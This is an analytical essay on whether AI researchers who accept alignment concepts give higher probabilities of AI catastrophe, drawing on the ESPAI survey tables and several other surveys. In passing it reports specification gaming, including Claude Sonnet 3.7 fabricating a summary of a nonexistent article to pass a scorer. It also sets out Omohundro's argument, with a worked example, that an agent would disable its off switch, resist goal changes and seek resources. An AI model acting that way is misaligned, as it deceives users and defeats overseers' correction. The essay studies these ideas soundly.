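# Acceptance of core alignment concepts and AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe

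## The concepts, the risk estimates and how they could be linked

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI could become. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasted these two views and surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Part of Field's explanation was that many sceptics may never have encountered the ideas behind the concern.

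Testing that suggestion requires asking the same people what they know or think about certain ideas from AI safety research and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent outcome. This probability is their catastrophe estimate, informally called P(doom).

The largest collection of such estimates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. The 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).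 The median was 5%, but a smaller number of high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

### The concepts

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend and not merely what they specified. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an example from a boat-racing video game. OpenAI had trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track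 good racing closely enough. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, knocking them over each time. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20% more than human players. This was not a malfunction, because the score was what the researchers had trained the program to maximise.

Language models also game their instructions when given office work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model has to complete a batch of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the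 scoring program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of openly available models, reinforcement learning aimed at better reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. These results make it hard to deny that a model can meet a specification without doing what its users intended. Researchers can still dispute whether this will remain a nuisance for engineers or become dangerous as systems grow more capable.

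Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and gave a ten-minute version the next year, which is available as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a chess robot that always picks the action it predicts will lead to the most good chess. Nobody has built in any wish to survive or to own things.

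- A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess. By the robot's own measure, then, actions that let people switch it off score badly and actions that prevent it score well.
- More computing power, energy and time make for more and better chess, so getting hold of them scores well too.
- If someone rewrites the robot's goal from chess to checkers, less chess will follow. The present goal therefore counts against allowing the change.
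- A better algorithm pays off in every later game, which favours self-improvement.

The same reasoning applies to a system that proves theorems or makes paperclips, because no step depends on anything specific to chess. To express the shutdown argument in numbers, let V(on) be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if it keeps running, and V(off) how much if it is shut down. An action that cuts the chance of shutdown by d is then worth d × (V(on) − V(off)) to the agent. A robot that expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on, and none otherwise, gains 100 expected wins from cutting the risk of shutdown by ten percentage points. It will therefore disable the switch if doing so takes only as long as playing five games.

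The same line shows that the argument fails for a goal that shutdown serves, such as the goal of turning oneself off, which Omohundro set aside as perverse. It also fails when the agent would lose more by interfering than it would gain, and it does not apply to a system that does not choose its actions by their predicted results. Omohundro allowed for exceptions when he called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which describes a default that designers might overcome.

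Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. He wrote that there are certain instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone would not make a system kind.

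Bostrom also qualified the thesis, noting that a program that can copy itself may have little use for the survival of any one copy. He added that an agent that can't easily gather resources, or is surrounded by rivals of equal power, may find that expanding isn't worth the effort. The philosopher Gallow later tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* and found that even randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards keeping its desires and leaving less to chance. Other philosophers have published objections. Tests of today's systems are limited evidence, since the thesis concerns more capable agents. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models to work as system administrators and estimated rates of unprompted power-seeking between zero and about 5%.

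Two more terms appear in Field's questionnaire. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions that differ in scope. The 2016 definition concerns making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient, while the 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. One approach, described in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is to split a hard judgement into simpler ones that a person can make, and then recombine them. Because scalable oversight is a research problem and not a prediction, researchers can disagree about its importance but can hardly call it false.

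Coherent extrapolated volition is more obscure. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as an aim for a very powerful AI. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without getting him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we would like to be, and only where those improved wishes agree.

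### Knowing a concept, accepting it and giving a number

Surveys often conflate recognition, endorsement and catastrophe estimates, though a person can have any one without the others. Recognition, which some questionnaires call familiarity, is having heard of a concept or being able to say what it means. Endorsement is judging the concept, or the argument behind it, correct or important. A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

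Omohundro has met many people who understood his argument but angrily rejected it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled members of his lecture audiences standing up, red in the face, and shouting things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

People can also accept a concept without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. These shares add up to 114%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted the substance of the thesis while knowing at most its name. Anyone who asked only about the term would count these respondents as ignorant of the idea.

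Omohundro shows that a researcher can endorse a core alignment concept without despairing. He argued that a chess robot would resist being turned off. He also said he had seen no evidence that giving such systems goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, though simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. He wanted an engineering discipline for safe goals and seems to have thought one achievable.

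A respondent can also give a high estimate without relying on any of these concepts. The ESPAI question covers catastrophe from "future AI advances" in general, so someone who fears an AI-assisted war or a man-made epidemic can answer 30% without considering whether an agent would resist being switched off. One of Field's respondents complained that people attribute the danger to rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

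Someone who accepts both the alignment problem and instrumental convergence still needs further premises to reach a high estimate of catastrophe: that people will build AI systems that pursue goals across the world very competently, that the safeguards on those systems will fail, and that nobody will be able to reverse the failure. Bostrom noted some of these gaps in the argument. His most alarming cases concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he allowed that designers might make promoting human welfare the agent's best way to achieve its own goal. On his account, the danger comes when circumstances change and that is no longer true.

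Each premise matters only if the ones before it hold, so the probabilities multiply. A researcher who gives 90% to the building of such systems, 60% to the failure of safeguards if they are built, and 60% to that failure being permanent would arrive at about 32%. A colleague who gives 50%, 10% and 10% would arrive at 0.5%, lower by a factor of about 65, even though both accept the two concepts. Each would add something for other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says more generally that estimates are very sensitive to assumptions about how AI develops, how hard alignment is and how institutions respond. Its list of published estimates includes 46% for Paul Christiano and above 95% for Yudkowsky, both alignment researchers who have known these arguments for years.

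The concepts and the risk estimates could still be linked, but the link might be weak, and its size may depend on whether a survey measured recognition or endorsement of the concepts.

### Reading a correlation

Researchers usually express such a link as a correlation coefficient, r, a number from −1 to 1. To calculate it, they measure how far each of a person's two answers lies above or below the group's average for that question, in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average). They multiply each person's two distances and average the products. The coefficient is positive if people who are high on one measure are usually high on the other, negative if they are usually low on the other, and near zero if there is no straight-line pattern.

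Field found a correlation of r = −.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", so respondents who knew the term better tended to dismiss the risk less. The two measures share about 5% of their variation (r squared). A respondent one standard deviation above average in familiarity would score, on average, about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point agreement scale. The association is modest, and many respondents don't fit it. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 111 respondents. If all of them answered both items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.40 to −.05. The correlation doesn't show which answer, if either, led to the other.

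### What could produce the link

Field interprets the link as a result of learning. On this view, people who study the arguments find them persuasive and raise their estimates, while people who never encounter them have no reason to. If so, teaching the concepts should raise estimates. The cleanest test randomly assigns people to receive either the arguments or something else, so that the groups don't otherwise differ systematically. But a few minutes with an excerpt is much less exposure than months of study, so a null result would be stronger evidence against the idea that people merely lack a definition than against the idea that long immersion changes minds.

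Self-selection works in the opposite direction, with people who are already worried or interested choosing to study the subject, attend the event or answer the survey. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered the ESPAI question on which the organisers modelled theirs. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

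If self-selection explains the link, teaching people the concepts should have little effect on their worry, and the link should be weaker among people in the same profession. Suppose that one respondent in ten is a safety researcher, that safety researchers average two standard deviations above everyone else in both familiarity and worry, and that familiarity and worry are unrelated within each group. The correlation across all respondents would still be about .26, slightly stronger than Field's figure. Comparing people within professions removes this effect, but it can also remove the effect of real learning, since safety researchers may have become worried by studying safety. A link that vanishes within professions is therefore weaker evidence for self-selection than it first appears.

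Framing effects are changes in answers caused by a question's wording, order or examples rather than its substance. Researchers can test for them by varying the wording at random, as Grace and colleagues did when asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave some respondents fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and gave the rest fixed probabilities and asked for dates. The year with a 50% chance was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. If wording can double the forecast time until machines reach this level, it could plausibly also shift estimates of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But wording that raises everyone's estimate equally changes the average without changing the correlation between those estimates and acceptance of the concepts. Framing can create such a correlation only if the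 questionnaire affects both answers, for instance by describing the alignment problem in alarming terms just before asking for the estimate, or if people who know the vocabulary read the question differently from people who do not.

A person's general outlook on AI may also produce both their answer about instrumental convergence and their risk estimate. Field found that respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view. Someone who holds the tool view has no reason to go past the first step of Omohundro's derivation, which assumes a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and has little reason to give a high risk estimate. If outlook explains both answers,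 the answer about instrumental convergence should correlate with many others, such as those about off switches and how fast to build AI. The link between the concept and the estimate should be weaker among people who share an outlook, and teaching a single concept should change little unless it also changes how a person pictures the technology. Outlook, self-selection and learning can also reinforce one another. For example, a student who already pictures AI as an agent may pick up the safety literature for that reason, learn the concepts there and become more worried.

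## What AI Impacts respondents said about the alignment problem

In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, AI Impacts showed about half of its respondents a short statement of the alignment problem. Of those who answered, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. In the same survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. The published totals rule out some possibilities, but they don't show the size or direction of any link between these answers. They therefore can't establish that researchers accept the concept without fearing the catastrophe, or that the 54% who take the problem seriously are the ones with the high estimates.

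These are still the newest figures, as AI Impacts had listed no results from its 2024 survey on its blog by January 2026. They show what researchers thought in October 2023, and many may have changed their minds after three years of fast progress.

### Who answered and what they saw

AI Impacts invites authors regardless of their research topic, and only a small share of them specialize in safety. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at five conferences and one journal, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for completing the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

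The 2016 and 2022 waves covered only two of those conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. The addition of more conferences in 2023 probably doesn't explain differences between the waves, because the 58% of respondents that year who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. At each stage the survey software picked one of several blocks of questions at random, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the draws at different stages were uncorrelated, except for one choice of format for the forecasting questions. So the people who answered any one question are a random sample of everyone who took part.

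In the stage about AI safety, 1,322 researchers answered a question about the alignment problem and 1,329 answered one about how much society should prioritise safety research. Together they make up almost exactly the number who finished the survey, so AI Impacts seems to have given each person one of the two question blocks. By contrast, everyone had to give a probability for an extremely bad outcome, and nearly everyone also got one of three questions about extinction.

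### The argument respondents read

The questionnaire gave respondents an argument that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published in 2014, but did not ask whether they had heard of the alignment problem. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the text of the argument, which was the same in 2016.

Russell's concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not consciousness. A high-quality decision is one whose expected outcome scores well on the machine's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Russell sees two difficulties. The first is that the utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

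The passage then gives a mathematical reason why leaving something out of the objective can cause harm. Suppose a system controls n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Russell observes that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. He likens such results to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." For example, a system might divide 100 units of water a day between a factory and a river. It controls two variables, but its objective counts only the factory's output, which rises with every unit the factory uses. The best plan by that measure gives the factory all 100 units and leaves the river dry, because the objective gives the river no weight against even the smallest gain in output.

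Respondents were shown the argument, so their answers measure whether they agreed with it, not whether they already knew it. The passage also combines two concepts, the alignment problem (Russell's first difficulty) and instrumental convergence (his second). A researcher who accepted the first but rejected the second had no way to say so.

### How they answered

Three questions followed the passage: whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard it is. The last two asked for a comparison with other problems in AI. AI Impacts gives the 2023 answers in full:

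| Question | Lowest answer | | Middle | | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important? | Not a real problem: 5% | Not important: 9% | Moderately: 32% | Very: 41% | Among the most important: 13% |
| Valuable to work on today? | Much less: 8% | Less: 22% | As valuable: 39% | More: 22% | Much more: 9% |
| Hard? | Much easier: 3% | Easier: 10% | As hard: 30% | Harder: 36% | Much harder: 21% |

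Only 14% of respondents rejected the alignment problem outright, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought work on it was more valuable than other work, while 30% thought it was less valuable. Since 54% called the problem at least very important, at least 23% must have done so without rating work on it as more valuable than other work. AI Impacts didn't ask why. Some may have thought that it was too early to make progress, or that enough people were already working on the problem.

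Respondents could also call the problem important without expecting a disaster. Russell's passage describes the bad result only as "highly undesirable", so a researcher could have been thinking of a recommendation system that maximises clicks at the expense of its users. In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh, below scenarios including false information, authoritarian control and inequality.

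In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, two thirds of respondents called the alignment problem at least moderately important, compared with 86% in 2023. The share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose from a third in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 answers without giving percentages, but they describe the same pattern as in 2023, with respondents rating the problem more important, more urgent and harder than in 2016. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the change therefore seems to have come before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

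### Their estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The question directly about extinction or disempowerment had the same median but a much higher mean, 16.2%.

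Grace and colleagues also report that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that a quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0%.

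The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though endorsement of Russell's problem rose a lot over that period. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If accepting the argument raised people's estimates by much, the median should have risen along with acceptance.

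This is weak evidence, though. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion on either side of it shifts. Something else, such as more work on safety, could have lowered estimates over the same period. And researchers did become less hopeful, in that their median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the later waves.

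### Whether AI will seek power

One question in the 2023 survey comes close to testing instrumental convergence separately. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least one of the leading AI systems of 2043 would show each of eleven traits. Around 650 to 670 people rated each trait. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance" (40% to 60%). Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister of the traits, because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it.

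Other traits got much more support. For instance, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often surprise people. Unexpected solutions can be welcome, so the first figure only loosely measures belief in the alignment problem. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers found it easier to believe that machines would pursue goals in unintended ways than that they would gather power to do so. If so, much of the support for Russell's argument may come from agreement with its Midas half.

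The trait question only partly measures belief in instrumental convergence. The thesis is about what capable goal-directed agents tend to do by default, while respondents were forecasting what AI systems would be like in 2043. A researcher could accept the thesis and still answer "unlikely" because she expects designers to suppress the tendency, or doubts that AI systems in 2043 will be the right kind of agents. Another could reject it and answer "likely" because she is sure somebody will tell an AI to help win an election or take over a company. A single power-seeking system would count, which makes the low median more striking, though a median below 40% still leaves respondents far from dismissing the possibility.

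Some respondents have rejected the idea more directly. In both of the later waves, more than half said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The 2016 survey also asked what the most important misunderstandings were, and AI Impacts sorted the 74 replies into categories. Eleven people mentioned the belief that AI will control us or come into conflict with us, five mentioned the belief that AI will go outside its programming, and 13 said that people underestimate how far off general AI is. These answers contrast with Field's suspicion that sceptics have not encountered the ideas of AI safety.

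Many researchers who hold that opinion also consider Russell's problem important. In 2023, 55% blamed misunderstandings at least to a large extent, and 86% of a separate random sample called the problem at least moderately important. The two figures add up to 141%, so at least about four in ten researchers must have held both views.

### What the totals can establish

Grace and colleagues report the totals for the question about Russell's argument and for the catastrophe estimates, but not how each respondent answered both. The same arithmetic can show how much we can infer from those totals.

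The alignment problem was very important or among the most important to 54% of respondents, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share who did both could be as high as 38%, if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one. It could also be zero, because the two shares add up to only 92% and the groups need not overlap.

The profession would look very different under each of these possibilities. The table below shows four of them, each with a correlation coefficient calculated by scoring each person 1 or 0 on each measure.

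| Share of all respondents doing both | Endorsers giving at least 10% | Other respondents giving at least 10% | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 83% | −.85 |
| 21% | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| 26% | 48% | 26% | .23 |
| 38% | 70% | 0% | .72 |

All four rows produce the same published totals. In the first row, everyone with a high estimate thinks the problem is less than very important, which is hard to believe. In the second, there is no link between respondents' estimates and how important they think the problem is. In the third, the link is as strong as the one Field found between familiarity with instrumental convergence and taking catastrophic risk seriously, and respondents who think the problem is at least very important are nearly twice as likely as the others to give an estimate of at least 10%. In the fourth, everyone with a high estimate thinks the problem is at least very important.

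The totals show that many researchers endorse the problem without giving a high estimate. If 54% endorse it and at most 38% of respondents give 10% or more, then at least 16% of respondents endorse it and give less than 10%. Only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more, so at least 44% of respondents, or four fifths of the endorsers, thought the problem very important but put the chance of the extremely bad outcome below 25%. Sampling error could move these figures by a few points, but it wouldn't change the conclusion that accepting Russell's argument as important is not enough to produce an estimate above 25%. Testing whether it makes such an estimate more likely would require each respondent's answers to both questions.

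### The calculation nobody seems to have published

AI Impacts has put the anonymised 2023 responses online, including those pairs of answers, and when Grace released the 2022 data, she invited readers to analyse it and share what they found. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced an open-source codebase by Tom Adamczewski for analysing the 2023 data, but the accompanying report, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), is about when respondents expect AI milestones. Grace and colleagues break down the risk estimates by how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by their view of Russell's argument. There appears to be no published table comparing respondents' risk estimates with their views of the argument.

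An analyst could easily check whether respondents who rated the alignment problem as more important also gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Nearly all of the 1,322 people who rated the problem's importance also gave such a probability. The analyst would sort them into the five levels of importance, then compare the median estimate at each level and the share giving at least 10%. About 185 people said that the problem was not real or not important, which is enough for a rough estimate among sceptics.

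Any single summary number should be a rank correlation, which replaces each answer with its rank from lowest to highest. This suits the importance ratings, which have only five ordered levels, and keeps a few very high catastrophe estimates from dominating the result. The margin of error for a correlation near zero would be about .05 either way with 1,322 people, and more than three times as wide with Field's sample of 111.

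Repeating the comparison with the question about difficulty would help with interpretation, because a researcher who thinks the problem is important but easy to solve has little reason to expect a catastrophe. It would also help to compare the answers separately for respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had barely thought about it, since prior interest could produce both answers.

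Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because the importance question is close to a measure of worry. A researcher who already fears an AI catastrophe will naturally call an argument about AI risk important, whatever she thinks of its premises. The trait question has a little less of this problem, because it is about what AI systems will do, not how much the matter deserves attention. Its answers could be compared with the catastrophe estimates in the same way, with a sample of about 650.

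Because the safety block split respondents at random, the survey can be used to test whether reading Russell's argument changed their estimates of extinction risk. The extinction questions came at the end of the survey. If they followed the safety block, as the slightly smaller number of answers suggests, about half of the respondents had just read the argument when they gave their estimates. Any difference between the two halves, beyond what chance would produce, would be an effect of the block they saw. The plain extinction question should have about 660 respondents in each half, enough to detect a difference of roughly three percentage points in the mean. Those who didn't read Russell's argument read a definition of safety research that mentioned long-term existential risks, so the test would compare his argument with a passing mention of the danger.

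## Estimates from researchers who had thought more about advanced AI

Researchers who have thought more about machines smarter than people have had more chances to come across the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, so the amount of thought they report is an indirect measure of their exposure to these concepts. In the surveys that allow a comparison, researchers who had thought more usually gave higher estimates of catastrophe. The gap was large between groups recruited in different places in 2012 and 2013, but small among ESPAI respondents in 2023, apart from one published figure that is almost certainly a mistake.

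### Theorists and technical researchers in 2012

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Two were close to the theory of advanced AI: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and those who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The other two, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, were more technical.

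Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, a format ESPAI later used. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the average probability each group gave this outcome and the median year by which the group saw a 50% chance of human-level machines, as listed in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

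| Group | Respondents | 50% chance of human-level machines by | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 2040 | 8% |
| Greek association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |

Weighted by size, the two theoretical groups averaged about 22% and the two technical groups about 7%. Different expectations about timing don't explain the gap, since the AGI group's mean probability was three times that of the most-cited authors even though both gave the same median year. The AGI group also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability, 28% compared with 20% among the most-cited authors. Its members seem to have expected advanced AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

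These groups differed in much more than their knowledge of the arguments. Someone who travels to a conference on AGI probably already thinks that AGI is possible and important, and one of the two AGI conferences was specifically about its impacts. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group, compared with 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in the Greek association. The technical groups were also small enough for one answer to noticeably change the mean. Among 29 people, changing one answer from 0% to 90% raises the mean by about three percentage points.

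### How ESPAI measures prior thought

ESPAI offers a better comparison, because its respondents all come from the same population of published authors. It asks them how much they have thought about when HLMI will arrive and, separately, about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The second question has five possible answers, and AI Impacts lists an example for each in its FAQ. "Very little" means that respondents can't remember thinking about the subject, "a little" that it has come up in conversation a few times, and "a moderate amount" that they read something about it now and again. "A lot" means that they have thought about it enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" that they have a particular interest in it.

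None of these answers refers to a concept from AI safety. A researcher who has spent years studying automation and wages could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having heard of instrumental convergence. Another who read Omohundro's argument once, found a flaw in it and moved on might answer "a little". The scale also groups together people who strongly disagree. Yampolskiy and LeCun have both thought about the subject a great deal, and their estimates are about as far apart as possible.

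### The 2022 answers

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, split the 2022 ESPAI answers by how much respondents had thought about HLMI and how much they had thought about social impacts. It compared the shares who gave at least a 5% chance to each of three possibilities: an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and this happening because people couldn't control AI. It also compared the shares who wanted society to give safety research more priority. Respondents who had thought more about HLMI believed more in the existential risks and supported safety research more, and the same was true of those who had thought more about social impacts.

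The error bars in that analysis show one standard error of each proportion, which is roughly how far a sample's percentage typically falls from the percentage in the whole population. For a share p among n people, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In 2022, 559 people answered the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, but only 149 answered the general extinction question and 162 the one about control. If the 149 were spread evenly over five levels of thought, each level would have about 30 people, and a share near 50% would have a standard error of nine points. Two such groups would have to differ by about 25 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. For the question about long-run outcomes, with about 112 people at each level, the difference would have to be about 13 points. Error bars of one standard error can therefore be clearly separate even when the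 evidence for a difference is weak.

In the same analysis, academics were significantly more concerned than people in industry about extinction from AI in general, but significantly less concerned about extinction from a failure to control AI. This reversal is hard to explain, because the general question already includes failures of control. It may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions. In the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both academia and industry.

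In the 2022 analysis, researchers with at most five years' experience and those who had attended university in North America were also more concerned. If those groups had also thought more about HLMI, some of the apparent effect of thinking about it could be due to their experience or where they studied. The analysis examined one characteristic at a time, so it can't separate these effects.

### The 2023 answers

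Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median answer of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or "very little".

The difference between the groups may be slight, even though the median nearly doubles. Answers cluster on round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change theirs. Across the three versions of the extinction question, about 47% of all respondents gave at least 10%. If the high-thought group's median was 9%, at most half of that group gave 10% or more. That is at most about three percentage points higher than the share in the whole sample. Because the group made up roughly two fifths of the sample, the gap between it and everyone else was at most about six points.

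Researchers in the low-thought group had at most discussed the subject a few times, yet half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore does not seem to be enough to keep estimates near zero. About half of all respondents saw Russell's argument during the survey, so some of this group did get a short introduction, but that is far less exposure than years of interest would bring.

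General experience in AI is not associated with concern in the same way. Overall, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Seniority therefore doesn't explain the higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about advanced AI.

### A conflict between two published tables

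One comparison in the 2023 results suggests a much stronger link. In an appendix table by Grace and colleagues, 71% of the high-thought group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the low-thought group. But the next table gives the median probability of that outcome as 5% in both groups.

At least one of the two tables must be wrong. A median of 5% means that at least half of the group answered 5% or less, so at most half can have answered more than 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. In the first table, 41% of the high-thought group gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, but in the second, that group's median is 15%, which would require at least half to have answered more than 10%.

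| Outcome and group | Share said to give more than 10% | Published median | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, low thought | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Extremely bad, high thought | 71% | 5% | No |
| Extremely good, low thought | 68% | 10% | No |
| Extremely good, high thought | 41% | 15% | No |

The table with the 71% and 34% figures is more likely to be the wrong one, because those figures are hard to reconcile with the survey's overall total. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 37.8%, or about 1,022, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The high-thought group had 1,113 members and the low-thought group 621. If 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave such an answer, they would account for about 1,001 of the 1,022. Only about 20 of the remaining 970 people, or 2%, could then have done so. A rate that low is not believable for researchers who had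 thought a moderate amount, since the rates among those who had thought less and more would both be far higher.

Two small slips would explain all of this. Someone may have swapped the 71% and the 41% in the high-thought column, and the table may report people who gave *at least* 10% rather than *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues made the second slip elsewhere in the paper, writing that 51% of respondents gave one version of the extinction question a "greater than 10% chance". The median answer to that version was exactly 10%, so the 51% must include people who answered 10%.

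With both changes, every share is consistent with its median. The shares are also consistent with the overall total. If 41% of the high-thought group and 34% of the low-thought group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, the total implies that 37% of the remaining respondents did, which is between the two. This reconstruction is an inference that could be checked against the anonymised responses.

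No published correction seems to exist. Grace and colleagues kept the same numbers in both tables when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025. They also relied on the doubtful table in their discussion, where they cited the appendix for the statement that people who had thought more gave higher credence to extremely bad outcomes. The AI Impacts results page, last edited in July 2025, has no breakdown by prior thought, and Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis is about the timing of AI progress.

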